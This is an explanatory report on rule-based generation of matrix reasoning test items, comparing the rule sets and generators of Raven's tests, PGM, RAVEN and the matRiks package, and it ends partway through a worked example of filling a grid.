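# Generating Matrix Reasoning Tests from Rules: Rule Families, Subtypes and Controlled Difficulty

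## What a matrix reasoning item is and why tests are generated

Matrix reasoning items are visual puzzles. The solver sees a grid of figures with one cell empty, works out how the figures change from cell to cell, and picks the figure that belongs there. Psychologists have used these puzzles in intelligence tests since the 1930s, and researchers in artificial intelligence now use very large collections of them to train and test models. People drew every puzzle by hand for decades, but programs now produce them in bulk by combining a small set of rules.

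### The parts of an item

Here is a small example, with the figures in words instead of pictures.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 circle | 2 squares | 3 triangles |
| Middle row | 2 triangles | 3 circles | 4 squares |
| Bottom row | 3 squares | 4 triangles | ? |

The solver may choose between five circles, four circles, five squares and four squares.

The number of shapes goes one, two, three across the top row and two, three, four across the middle row. The bottom row starts with three and four, so the missing cell should hold five shapes. Each complete row also has one cell of circles, one of squares and one of triangles, in an order that changes from row to row. The bottom row already has its squares and triangles, so the answer is five circles.

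The whole question, including the grid and the options, is an *item*. The number and type of shapes are *attributes*, which are features of the figures that can vary. A *rule* is a relation that an attribute's values follow along every row or every column. This item has one rule for number and one for type. Rules of the same kind form a *rule family*, and the number rule here belongs to the progression family. Suppose that all the shapes are black and the same size, so colour and size don't affect the answer. If their sizes varied at random, size would be a *noise attribute*, which is no help in finding the answer but which the solver would still have to look at before ignoring it.

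Wrong options can reflect specific mistakes. A solver who found the counting rule but missed the shape rule might pick five squares, and one who made the opposite mistake might pick four circles. Another wrong option, four squares, copies the cell above the gap. Many tests offer eight options, so a blind guess has a one-in-eight chance of being right. Some tests offer none. In *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (Koch, Spinath and colleagues, 2022), test-takers had to assemble the missing figure from 20 graphic elements, because people who see a list of options can sometimes find the answer by elimination without working out the rules.

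"Five circles" is the correct answer, but a determined solver could find some reason for any of the four options. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges this problem for matrix tests in general and notes that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. Generating items by program gives a firmer standard, because the program chooses the rules before it draws the grid, and an option is right if it fits those rules. Solving the item then means working back from the figures to the rules that produced them.

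### Raven's Progressive Matrices

The British psychologist John Raven made the format famous. He developed it with Lionel Penrose in 1936 and published the first test in 1938. Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices contain 60 items in five sets, and the items become harder within each set. Two other versions followed, the Coloured Progressive Matrices for children under 12, older adults and people with learning difficulties, and the Advanced Progressive Matrices for people of above-average ability, such as university students. None of the tests requires reading or writing, which helped them spread quickly. From 1942, every entrant to the British armed forces took a 20-minute version.

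Psychologists consider these tests a measure of *fluid intelligence*, which Raymond Cattell defined in 1963 as the ability to solve new problems that depend little on schooling or culture. Raven's is reputed to be the best single measure of general intellectual ability. Clinicians use Raven's and similar tests to assess patients, and employers use them to select staff.

That reading of the score holds only if the problems are new to the person solving them. Someone who has seen an item before can remember the answer, and someone who has practised on many similar items can learn which rules to try first. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, therefore call for keeping the stimuli out of wide circulation. By 1998 the public knew Raven's items so well that new parallel forms of the standard and coloured tests came out, with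 each new item matched in difficulty to an old one.

### Why testers need so many items

Giving people a parallel form when they retake a test reduces the gain from practice but does not remove it. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a critical review of item-writing methods, brings together meta-analyses of retesting across many kinds of ability test. People who retake the identical test gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, or about six points on the usual IQ scale, while those who take an alternate form gain 0.22 to 0.23. If the new form uses the same rules with different shapes, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. The gains also do not carry over to broader abilities, so a higher score the second time mostly reflects skill at this type of question. Studies that follow people over years, such as studies of ageing, therefore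 need items that differ in their rules as well as their drawings.

When an organisation tests people on many dates, early test-takers can memorise items and pass them on. The leaked items then become easier and separate strong from weak solvers less well, and the test starts to measure memory as well as reasoning. The test also becomes unfair, since only some candidates know that it reuses items and are willing to exploit this.

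One defence is *adaptive testing*, in which a computer picks each item according to the answers so far, usually a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Candidates then rarely see the same test, and each needs fewer items for an equally reliable score. But the computer needs many items at every level of difficulty. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite an estimate that a 40-item adaptive exam with two sittings a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 items. Using another estimate, that each item traditionally written by experts costs $1,500 to $2,500, they calculate that the bank alone would cost $3 million to $5 million. These numbers come from educational and professional exams, so they are at best a rough guide for matrix tests.

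Many handwritten items never reach a test. Developers try out each item on a sample of people and discard it if, for instance, strong solvers do no better on it than weak ones. In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* (2004), Susan Embretson estimates that 30 to 50 percent of items are typically lost, often for unclear reasons. At that rate, a developer who wants 2,000 usable items has to write about 2,900 to 4,000. Writers also struggle to produce items that exceed their own ability, so few items measure the top of the scale.

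Generating items automatically reduces this waste but does not eliminate it. In most applications that the 2025 review covers, developers still discarded 10 to 30 percent of their generated items after trying them out. The exception is a method whose generator includes a separate quality check, which blocks features that make an item hard for reasons other than the reasoning it should measure. Its developers report discarding 1 percent or less.

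Artificial intelligence research greatly increased the demand for items. Researchers have written programs to solve figural analogies since 1964, but the early programs had built-in strategies and needed only a few problems. A neural network has to learn from examples, often hundreds of thousands, and then be tested on a separate set of unseen items. Prior exposure to test items is a more serious worry with networks than with people, because a network can memorise far more items. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, concludes that data-driven AI almost immediately needed more items than already existed or than human writers could produce.

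### From 648 items to more than a million

The first large step towards automation was a procedure for making 3×3 matrices, published in 1986 by the psychologists Lutz Hornke and Michael Habon, who hired university students to carry it out by hand. They treated writing an item as the reverse of solving it. The writer first chooses the mental operations a solver will need, then draws a grid that requires them.

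As Yang and colleagues describe it, a student made every item by choosing from short, fixed lists:

- *The rule.* The procedure offered eight options, among them leaving a figure unchanged, adding or subtracting its parts, and changing it step by step.
- *The direction.* A rule could run along the rows or down the columns.
- *The arrangement.* If an item had two rules, the student also chose how to combine them visually. Under *separation* each rule governed a different figure, say a circle and a square side by side. Under *integration* the rules governed different attributes of one figure, such as the size and shading of a single square. Under *embedding* they governed different parts of one figure.

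The students then filled in the design from a given set of shapes, with at most two rules per item, and produced 648 items. Yang and colleagues judge these less varied and less complex than expert designers' items, but know of nobody who had "automatically" created so many before. The students had so little discretion that a computer could have followed the procedure, and the three choices explained a fair part of the items' difficulty.

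Computers took over the drawing in the following decades. Embretson's program ITEMGEN1, from 2002, fills blueprints called *item structures* with randomly selected shapes. Each structure fixes an item's rules and how its figures are displayed. To test the idea on matrices, she had drawn up 30 structures and made five items from each. When she later analysed answers to 90 items from 30 structures, items with the same structure behaved much alike, which suggests that the choice of shapes matters little once the structure is fixed. Freund, Hofer and Holling (2008), in *Explaining and controlling for the psychometric properties of computer-generated figural matrix items*, gave 169 people 25 computer-made items with larger 4×4 grids over the internet. All 25 fitted the statistical model used for scoring. In 2010 a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States released software that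 imitates Raven's standard test. People found a bank of 840 of its items about as hard as the originals.

Generators built for AI research produce far more items. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind created the Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million items for training, 20,000 for tuning models and 200,000 for the final test. The training set alone is more than 1,800 times the size of Hornke and Habon's bank. A second dataset, RAVEN, followed in 2019, and according to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), researchers have tested almost all data-driven models for such puzzles on one or both. Researchers also still build smaller item banks partly by hand. For the Open Matrices Item Bank, Koch and colleagues gave two students lists of rule combinations and a drawing tool, and an algorithm checked that every item was solvable and contained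 the intended rules. More than 2,500 applicants to German medical schools tried the resulting 220 items, and all but one item fit the statistical model.

### What a generator offers

A generator can keep making new test items, and it stores the rules behind each one. With a handmade test, researchers have to work out afterwards which rules the author had in mind, and they may disagree. Because the rules of a generated item are already known, researchers can sort a person's or a model's answers by rule and see, for instance, whether the errors cluster on one type of relation. They can also choose which rules appear in a model's training data. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a network that learns the idea of "increasing" from growing numbers and sizes, and then has to apply it to shapes that only become darker.

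Control over single features may be the larger gain for the study of difficulty. Embretson notes that in existing matrix tests, items with more rules also tend to have overlapping figures, so when people fail such an item, the cause could be the extra rules or the overlap. A generator can produce items with few or many rules, each with or without overlap. In the example at the start of this section, replacing every shape with a circle while keeping the counts removes the shape rule and leaves the counting rule unchanged. If the answer options are equally tempting in both versions, any difference in success suggests that the shape rule affects difficulty. The matRiks package by Epifania and colleagues, a free add-on for the statistics language R, can make this kind of change, and it can also keep the rules fixed and change only the surface.

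Generation does supply fresh items, but the supply is more limited than it looks from the number of items. Items from one template can look so similar that, as Gierl and Lai report, test developers call them "clones" or "Franken-items". If a template leaks, every item made from it is compromised, even if there are millions. The difficulty of a new item is also unknown. A developer has to try the item out on people or predict its difficulty from its features, and trying out every item in a large generated bank is often not feasible.

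Generating items also has a high initial cost, because someone must study how people solve the puzzles and build the program before it can produce items cheaply. In 2004, Embretson thought this investment could eventually lead to a test with no stored items, in which the computer would create each question to suit the person taking it. As of August 2025, the review of item-writing methods had found only one attempt at such a test, which had got no further than a beta version.

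## Choosing the rules

The designer of a matrix generator has to give the program a list of rules to pick from. The list limits which relations the items can test and which categories researchers can later use to sort answers by rule. The rules in PGM and RAVEN derive from the same list, which three psychologists published in 1990 after studying Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices.

### Five rules from Raven's test

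Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, tracked the eye movements of 12 university students who solved 34 of the test's 48 items and talked aloud as they worked. A second group of 22 students solved items in silence and then explained each answer. Five rules were enough to describe 32 of the 34 items:

- *Constant in a row.* A value stays the same across a row but may change from one row to the next.
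- *Quantitative pairwise progression.* A value such as size, position or number goes up or down between neighbouring cells, as when a row shows one, two and then three black squares.
- *Figure addition or subtraction.* The solver puts the figures of two cells together, or takes one away from the other, to get the third.
- *Distribution of three values.* Every row contains the same three values, for instance a diamond, a triangle and a square, one in each cell.
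- *Distribution of two values.* An element appears in two cells of a row and is missing from the remaining one.

The other two items followed different rules. Carpenter and colleagues analysed the matrices row by row, as most of their students did, but the columns in most items follow the same types of rule.

Some outside evidence supports such a short list. Raven's own notes, which his son showed to Carpenter and colleagues, describe six kinds of item that roughly match the five rules. In 1972, Jacobs and Vandeventer examined the figural analogies in 166 intelligence tests and found that 12 relations covered many of them. Several of the 12 closely resemble the rules in Raven's test. But this evidence comes from intelligence tests, so it shows which relations test writers like to use, and people can surely reason about many more.

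### The rules as formulas

The table below states the rules more exactly, because their short names leave out some differences. In it, a, b and c are the contents of the left, middle and right cells of a row. For the first four rules, they are numbers that may count shapes or mark steps on a scale of size or shade. For distribution of three, the numbers can also be just labels, such as 1 for a circle and 4 for a star.

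For the last four rules, each cell holds a set of elements. For example, a cell might have three fixed places, numbered 1 to 3, that can each hold a dot. A cell with dots in places 1 and 2 is the set {1, 2}.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | a = b = c | 4, 4, 4, then 2, 2, 2 |
| Progression | b = a + d and c = b + d, where d is −2, −1, 1 or 2 | 1, 3, 5, then 4, 6, 8 (d = 2) |
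| Arithmetic | c = a + b, or c = a − b | 2, 3, 5, then 1, 5, 6 |
| Distribution of three | a, b and c are the same three values in every row, in a new order | 1, 4, 6, then 6, 1, 4 |
| AND | c = the elements in both a and b | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2} |
| OR | c = the elements in a or b or both | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| XOR | c = the elements in a or b but not both | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} |
| Distribution of two | each element in the row is in exactly two of a, b and c | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} |

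The progression steps come from *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which lets a value rise or fall by 1 or 2 from cell to cell. Within one item, the step of a progression and the sign of an arithmetic rule stay the same in all three rows, because otherwise a solver couldn't use the complete rows to work out the incomplete one.

The distribution-of-three rule needs its values in a different order in each row. If every row ran 1, 4, 6, each column would hold a single value, and the solver could copy the cell above the gap. The package matRiks produces such a grid when a user applies its shape rule along the rows only. Applying the rule down the columns as well shifts the order from row to row.

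AND, OR and XOR (short for "exclusive or") are set operations. OR can look like arithmetic, but they give the same result only when the first two cells have no element in common. In the OR example, the first two cells contain two dots each. Adding the counts gives four dots, but OR gives three because both cells have a dot in place 2 and OR keeps only one copy.

### XOR and distribution of two

The last two rows of the table have the same example for a reason, which we can see by tracking a single element, such as a dot in place 1. We write 1 for a cell that contains the element and 0 for a cell that doesn't. The first two cells then have four possible combinations of values, and each set operation determines the third cell's value for each combination.

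| First cell | Second cell | Third cell under AND | Third cell under OR | Third cell under XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under XOR, the number of cells that contain the dot is 0, 2, 2 and 2 from top to bottom, so the dot is in exactly two cells or in none. The totals are 0, 2, 2 and 3 under OR, and 0, 1, 1 and 3 under AND.

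A row follows XOR if and only if every element that appears in it appears in exactly two cells, which is distribution of two. For each element, a, b and c are 1 if it appears in the first, second and third cell respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. XOR is addition modulo 2 (adding and keeping only the remainder after division by 2), so it requires c = a + b modulo 2, which holds exactly when a + b + c is even. The sum can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it is even only when the element appears in no cells or in exactly two. Carpenter and colleagues also note that a distribution of two can count as "figure-addition-modulo-2".

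Their one-line definition of the rule is looser than that. It describes two values spread through a row, with nothing as the third value. Read literally, this also fits a row with a circle, a square and an empty cell. That row breaks XOR, because each shape appears only once and XOR would put both in the third cell. The rule matches XOR only when the two filled places contain the same element.

Because each element appears in two cells or none, XOR treats the three cells alike. The cells {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} follow the rule in any order, and any two of them determine the remaining one. OR lacks this symmetry, and two cells may not determine the remaining one. If the first cell is {1, 2} and the third is {1, 2, 3}, the second could be {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3}.

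XOR can also produce the same results as addition and subtraction, the two halves of Carpenter and colleagues' addition rule. When the first two cells share no elements, XOR keeps everything, as addition does. When the second cell contains only elements that are also in the first, XOR removes them, as subtraction does. A designer who wants solvers to discover XOR rather than one of these simpler rules has to include cells that overlap only in part.

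The matRiks package does this by construction. Epifania and colleagues split the figures into three groups, called P, Q and R here. The first cell shows P and R, and the second shows P and Q. The third cell shows P under AND, all three groups under OR, and Q and R under XOR. A complete row can never fit both OR and XOR, because P is always in the first two cells, so OR keeps it in the third and XOR removes it.

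### How many cells a rule involves

Barrett and colleagues suggest another way to group relations, by the number of cells that go into the calculation. In a *unary* relation, the program computes each cell from the one before it, as in a progression. In a *binary* relation, it picks two cells independently and combines them to make a third, as in AND, OR and XOR. In a *ternary* relation, all three cells together must meet a condition. Their example is *consistent union*, PGM's version of distribution of three, in which the cells take their values from a common set, such as a square, a circle and a triangle, in any order. By the same reasoning, constant is unary, since each cell is a copy of its neighbour, and arithmetic is binary.

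The grouping affects how much information the solver has to use from the complete rows. Suppose the bottom row is 4, 6 and a gap.

- If the rule is a progression, the row itself shows a step of 2, and the missing value is 8.
- If the rule is arithmetic, the row doesn't show whether to add or subtract. The solver has to find that out from the rows above, and then gets 10 or −2 (so in practice 10, if the value is a count of shapes).
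- If the rule is a distribution of three, neither the row nor the name of the rule gives the answer. The solver also needs the list of values, say 1, 4 and 6, and finds that 1 is missing.

Carpenter and colleagues saw something like this in their students. Apart from the constant rule, a progression was the only rule students could find by comparing two cells. The other rules required considering all three cells at once, and students who struggled with such items often kept looking for a single relation between pairs.

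### One pattern, several rules

A single row rarely settles which rule is at work. The row 1, 2, 3 is a progression with a step of 1. It is also an arithmetic row, since 1 + 2 = 3, and it could be the start of a distribution of three. The next row has to decide between them:

| First row | Second row | Rule that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Progression |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | Arithmetic |
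| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | Distribution of three |

In some items, no row shows which of two rules applies. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of an arrow that points to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, which could be a progression in which the arrow turns 120 degrees each time or a distribution of three directions. If the second row shows 4, 8 and 12 o'clock and the third starts with 8 and 12, both rules give 4 o'clock for the missing cell. On a circle with only three positions, every such progression is also a distribution of three.

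Both descriptions lead to the same answer, but which one the solver uses may still matter. In 21 of the 34 items, some students described a change from cell to cell while others listed the values in each row. Answers that came with a description of a change were wrong 31 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that came with a list of values.

Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the students. The highest-scoring students described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed values, while the lowest-scoring students did both equally often. So the students who preferred to look for a change may have been better at the test, and there were only 12 students in all. But a change could plausibly also be easier to work with. Someone who knows that the arrow turns by 120 degrees needs only one direction to work out the other two, and can apply the same turn to the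 next row, while someone who thinks in lists has to remember all three directions.

Distribution of two adds a further complication because part of the pattern is a missing figure. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs that imitated their students. FAIRAVEN, which performed like the median student, needed a counterpart for every figure in every cell, so it could not pair a figure with an empty place. The researchers left distribution of two out of its rules altogether. Many of the median students also failed these items. BETTERAVEN, the stronger program, could match a leftover figure with an empty place, and it solved all 32 items that fitted the five rules.

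People may also reach the right answer to a distribution of two by using a different rule. BETTERAVEN and the better students disagreed about the rule for only seven attributes, and in four of these the program found a distribution of two where the students described addition or subtraction. In one of the items, the students had to subtract some elements in one row and add them in another. Both could be right under XOR, which adds an element that is in only one of the first two cells and removes an element that is in both.

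Solvers also tend to notice some rules earlier than others. In Carpenter and colleagues' laboratory, Jan Maarten Schraagen gave people items that combined a progression with a distribution of two. People found the progression first in 83 percent of 86 correct solutions. Eye-catching figures could not explain this result, because each item had two versions with the rules swapped between the figures.

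This is a reason for designers to be careful about merging rules. Zhang and colleagues fold distribution of two into distribution of three, treating it as the same rule with "nothing" as one of the values. This fits a row with a circle, a square and an empty cell, but it fits less well when the same element fills two cells, because a distribution of three normally has three different values. In either case, researchers couldn't tell from a shared label whether a solver who failed the item had trouble with the list of values or with the missing figure. They can't recover that distinction later if the generator didn't record it, but they can still combine separate labels when they analyse the results.

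### Three rule sets compared

Carpenter and colleagues described their rules in words and pictures, but a generator needs something more formal. Wang and Su's *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2015) expressed matrices in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "in every row, the third value equals the sum of the first two". Their program produced hundreds of valid items per second, and in a study with 24 people, the generated items were statistically indistinguishable from real test items. PGM and RAVEN both build on this work, but PGM, RAVEN and matRiks each use a different set of rules.

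| Rule | PGM (2018) | RAVEN (2019) | matRiks (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Not on the list | Yes | Yes, as "identity" |
| Progression | Yes | Yes, in steps of 1 or 2 | For size and rotation, but not for number |
| Arithmetic | No | Yes | No |
| Distribution of three | Yes, as consistent union | Yes | Yes, for features such as shape and shading |
| Distribution of two | As XOR | Merged into distribution of three | As XOR |
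| AND, OR | Yes | Not by name | Yes |

Barrett and colleagues say that Carpenter and colleagues' catalogue inspired PGM, but PGM's list of rules is quite different. PGM has three set operations that aren't named in the catalogue. XOR matches the catalogue's distribution of two and OR resembles its figure addition, but AND has no counterpart. PGM has no arithmetic on numbers and no constant rule. An attribute without a rule either keeps one value throughout the grid or varies at random as a noise attribute. PGM's rules can run along rows or down columns.

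Zhang and colleagues set out to follow the 1990 list strictly, apart from the merged rule. Their rules apply only along rows, and every attribute that isn't noise must follow a rule. If such an attribute doesn't change within a row, it follows the constant rule.

The same name can also cover different rules. A progression in RAVEN has equal steps, so 1, 3, 5 qualifies and 1, 2, 5 doesn't. Barrett and colleagues ask only that the values strictly increase. The size rule in matRiks falls somewhere in between. It divides the dimensions of a figure by a multiple of the cell's place in the row, so that three squares have relative sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The squares shrink in a regular way, but not by equal amounts. Someone who compares a model's score on "progression" in two of these collections would therefore be comparing scores on somewhat different tasks. (How each program decides which attribute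 gets which rule is another difference, and a matter for the next step of the process.)

Epifania and colleagues began from the wider literature on people. They list 17 rules that earlier researchers had used and sort them by what the solver has to do:

- *Logical* rules, such as AND, OR, XOR and adding or subtracting objects, call for a deduction from the contents of two cells.
- *Quantitative* rules change an amount, such as the number of dots.
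- *Verbal-analytical* rules, which include both kinds of distribution, require the solver to put the pattern into something like a sentence.
- *Visuospatial* rules change how a figure looks, for instance its shape, filling, size or orientation.

These categories overlap because some of the 17 names refer to a relation and others to the attribute that changes. For example, a row with a triangle, a circle and a square is a distribution of three, and so verbal-analytical, but it is also a change in shape, and so visuospatial. A designer who wants to vary relation and attribute independently, as Barrett and colleagues do, has to separate them first.

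For the program itself, Epifania and colleagues switch to classifying rules by how to build a matrix rather than how to solve one. An *incremental* rule changes a feature by a regular amount from cell to cell. A *permutational* rule reorders a fixed set of figures or features. To tell them apart, one can swap two cells in a row. Three squares that shrink from left to right no longer follow the size rule if the first two trade places, whereas a hexagon, a pentagon and a square make up the same set in any order. The set operations and the identity rule belong to neither class.

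Line width is a borderline case. The package increases it by a constant amount from cell to cell, giving widths of 1, 2 and 3, but classes it as permutational. Both descriptions are correct because, as with the arrow, every row contains the same three widths.

The package offers fewer rules than its authors' list contains. In January 2026 it could not yet make a progression in the number of shapes, although its authors planned to add one. So it could not have produced the counting rule in the example item at the start of this report, while PGM and RAVEN could.

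### Counting the rules in an item

When Zhang and colleagues introduced RAVEN, they made two numerical comparisons with PGM that are not like for like and make RAVEN look far richer. They reported 8 "rule instantiations" for RAVEN and 5 for PGM, and an average of 6.29 rules per item for RAVEN and 1.37 for PGM.

RAVEN's 8 instantiations come from counting each setting of its four rules separately. Progression has four settings (+1, −1, +2 and −2), arithmetic has two (addition and subtraction), and constant and distribution of three count once each because they have no settings. PGM's 5 are its five relations, which include progression and consistent union, so the comparable number for RAVEN is four.

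RAVEN has 440,000 rule labels across 70,000 items, an average of 6.29 per item. The items are split evenly among seven layouts. Three of the layouts have a single part: one figure in the centre, a 2×2 grid of figures, or a 3×3 grid. The other four have two parts, such as a left and a right half or a small figure inside a large one, and each part has its own rules. One item of each layout therefore gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 parts in total.

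If each part has four rules, the seven items have 44 rules in total, an average of 6.29, which matches the published average. So a single-part item always has four rules and a two-part item always has eight. Five attributes in RAVEN can carry a rule: number, position, type, size and colour. Five rules per part would give 55 rules in total, an average of 7.86, so the published average implies that number and position share a rule. This makes sense because the positions of the shapes also determine how many there are.

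RAVEN's average of 6.29 rules per item includes constant rules, so every item counts as having four or eight. Before testing people on RAVEN, Zhang and colleagues let them practise on items in which only one rule was not a constant, and even these have at least four rules by this count. PGM's average includes only the relations that its generator draws, between one and four for each item. For example, a PGM item with growing shapes, no lines and no noise has one rule, the progression in size. RAVEN's method would also count the constant rules for number or position, type and colour, for a total of four.

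RAVEN's published total doesn't separate constants from other rules, so its exact average without constants is unknown. That average would match PGM's 1.37 only if 78 percent of RAVEN's rules were constants. If a quarter were, it would be about 4.7. RAVEN's items probably contain more rules that change something within a row than PGM's, but the true ratio is smaller than 6.29 to 1.37.

The number of rules per item in Raven's test for able adults depends on whether constants are counted. Carpenter and colleagues list the rules in each of the 32 items that they could classify, for a total of 78 rules, or 2.4 per item. Without the 18 constants, the total is 60, or 1.9 per item. The second count resembles PGM's, and by that count the average PGM item has fewer rules than the average item in Raven's test.

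Carpenter and colleagues checked how well the number of rules in an item predicted the share of students who got it wrong. The number of rules accounted for 57 percent of the variation between items when constants were left out, and 45 percent when they were included. Leaving constants out therefore predicted difficulty better, at least in this small sample of students and items.

A program, however, must account for constant features to solve an item, as Carpenter and colleagues found when they built theirs. Besides the rule for features that stay constant within a row, their programs used one for features that stay the same across the whole grid, such as a diamond outline in every cell. The researchers had overlooked this second rule in their own analysis because it was so obvious, and none of their students had mentioned it.

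## Filling the grid and checking that one answer follows

The program picks rules for each item from the designer's list, finds values that obey them and draws the cells. It must also make sure that the eight visible cells lead to a single answer, which is easy to get wrong because a few numbers often fit more than one rule.

### How PGM builds an item

Barrett and colleagues record the rules of an item as a list of *triples*, each naming a relation, an object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the colour of the shapes follows a progression. The objects are shapes, which occupy places in a small 3×3 grid inside each cell, and lines, which are larger drawings in the middle of the cell. An item can contain shapes, lines, or shapes on top of lines.

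The generator works in four steps:

1. *Choose the rules.* The program draws between one and four triples at random.
2. *Choose values that obey them.* For a progression in colour, it picks shades whose values rise along each row or down each column.
3. *Fill in the other attributes.* Each attribute without a rule gets a fixed value or becomes noise.
4. *Draw the picture.* The program turns the list of values into pixels.

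The values come from fixed lists. Shapes come in seven types, from circle to star, with ten sizes and ten shades of grey. A panel can hold from 0 to 9 shapes, in nine possible positions. Lines come in six types and ten shades.

However, people find ten shades of grey hard to tell apart, so an item with valid numerical values can still be unsolvable when drawn. When Barrett and colleagues prepared 18 sample items for human readers, they used only four clearly distinct values each for colour and size.

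### The 29 triples

PGM has five relations and seven combinations of object and attribute, which would make 35 triples. Barrett and colleagues allow 29 of them:

| Object and attribute | Relations allowed | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | All five | 5 |
| Shape colour | All five | 5 |
| Shape type | All five | 5 |
| Shape number | Progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Shape position | AND, OR, XOR | 3 |
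| Line colour | All five | 5 |
| Line type | AND, OR, XOR, consistent union | 4 |

Shapes account for 20 triples and lines for 9. Most of the missing combinations make sense. A count is not a set of elements, so AND cannot apply to it, and line types such as "vertical" and "diamond" have no natural order for a progression to follow. Some of the remaining triples are odd. XOR on colour, for example, treats each cell as a set of colours, so combining a cell of black and grey shapes with a cell of grey and white shapes gives a cell of black and white shapes. Barrett and colleagues admit that a person might not know what XOR means for sizes or shapes, even after learning to apply it to colours.

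Number and position can each follow a rule, but they are never both given rules in the same item, because the occupied places also determine how many shapes there are. If position follows XOR, every occupied place appears in exactly two cells of the row, so the row contains an even number of shapes. If number follows a progression with equal steps, the total is three times the middle count, so the two rules can hold together only if the middle count is even. The row 1, 2, 3 works, with a shape in place 1, then shapes in places 2 and 3, then shapes in all three. The row 2, 3, 4 has nine shapes and can't work. Barrett and colleagues call combining these two rules impossible, which is slightly too strong, but a program that drew them separately would repeatedly produce contradictions.

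This seems to be PGM's only ban on combining triples. The 29 triples form 406 pairs, and six of these join one of the two number triples to one of the three position triples. Removing those six leaves 400, the number of workable pairs Barrett and colleagues report. Their count must therefore include pairs that put two relations on one attribute, such as a progression and an OR on shape size. Only carefully chosen values could satisfy both relations.

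### Noise that looks like a rule

In the third step, Barrett and colleagues let an attribute vary at random only if it creates no further meaningful relation. A rough calculation shows why they need this condition. Take a noise attribute with ten values:

- Of the 1,000 possible rows of three values, 120 rise from left to right.
- In the bottom row the solver sees only two values. Of the 100 possible pairs, 36 rise and leave room for a still higher value.
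- The chance that all three rows look like a rising progression is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.36, or about 0.5 percent. The columns are equally likely to do so, which makes about 1 percent in total.

With one such attribute per item, PGM's 1.2 million training items would contain about 12,000 accidental progressions. A solver who noticed one would have good reason to reject the correct option, because its value for that attribute is random. But Yang and colleagues note that PGM's generator is not public, so outsiders can't check which relations it tests for.

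### RAVEN's image grammar

RAVEN's generator starts from the layout of the picture. A grammar describes how to build sentences from smaller parts, and Zhang and colleagues use an *image grammar* that does the same for pictures. It has five levels, which are easiest to see in a cell that shows a large circle with four small squares inside it:

- The *scene* is the whole cell.
- The *structure* is the way the cell divides into parts, here an outside and an inside.
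- A *component* is one of those parts.
- The *layout* says where figures can go within a component, here a single central place for the outside and a 2×2 grid for the inside.
- An *entity* is a single figure, such as one of the small squares.

Number and position belong to the layout, and type, size and colour belong to the entity. PGM's triples don't separate layout from entity, because they use "shape" for both the figures and their arrangement.

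The grammar could produce many arrangements, but RAVEN uses only seven layouts. Four of them have two parts: two halves side by side, two halves one above the other, a figure inside another, and a 2×2 grid inside a figure. Yang and colleagues inspected the code and found that all seven were hard-coded. They think that generating arrangements at random from the grammar would have made the dataset more varied and more difficult.

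RAVEN's program draws the rules first and then *prunes* the grammar, removing every option that could not satisfy them. For example, if the number of figures has to rise by 2 from cell to cell, a row needs at least 1, 3 and 5 figures, so a 2×2 grid, which holds only four, is removed. If the number rises by 1, the 2×2 grid is large enough, but the first cell can have only one or two figures. The program then picks an arrangement and starting values for each of the three rows and applies the rules to complete the row.

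Any attribute in PGM can be noise, whereas RAVEN has two noise attributes that never carry a rule. *Orientation* lets figures turn at random. When *uniformity* is off, figures within a cell can differ from each other, so a cell in an item about number might show a large black square next to a small grey triangle. RAVEN, like PGM, never combines number and position rules.

### What matRiks builds and rejects

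In the matRiks package by Epifania and colleagues, the user supplies the figure for the top-left cell and names the rules for the rows and columns. The function `mat_apply` copies the figure into every cell, applies the row rules, and then applies the column rules to the result. If a size rule runs in both directions and halves the figure at the first step across and the first step down, the central cell shows it at a quarter of its original size.

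Before it applies any rule, the function checks for set operations and stops with an error in three cases:

- The user combines a set operation with a rule that changes how figures look, such as size or rotation.
- The user asks for a set operation in a 2×2 matrix, where a row has no third cell to hold the result.
- The user applies two different set operations to the same figures, one along the rows and the other down the columns. The bottom-right cell would have to obey both, and they could call for different contents.

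Users can still combine such rules by placing them in separate layers. In the package's tutorial, one layer applies AND along the rows to a square made of four lines, and another applies OR down the columns to a flower with four petals. The program lays one matrix over the other, and the rules don't conflict because each applies to different figures.

In matRiks, every cell starts as a copy of the first, so a feature without a rule stays the same throughout the layer. This prevents noise from creating accidental relations, but it leaves the solver little to ignore.

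### From a rule list to nine cells

Suppose that a program has drawn these rules for an item, all of them along the rows:

- Number follows a progression with a step of 1.
- Type follows a distribution of three.
- Colour follows addition.
- Size is noise.

We can number the types from 1 for a circle to 5 for a hexagon, the shades from 0 for white to 9 for black, and the sizes from 1 to 6. The shapes fill the places inside a cell in reading order, so the solver doesn't need to find a rule for their positions.

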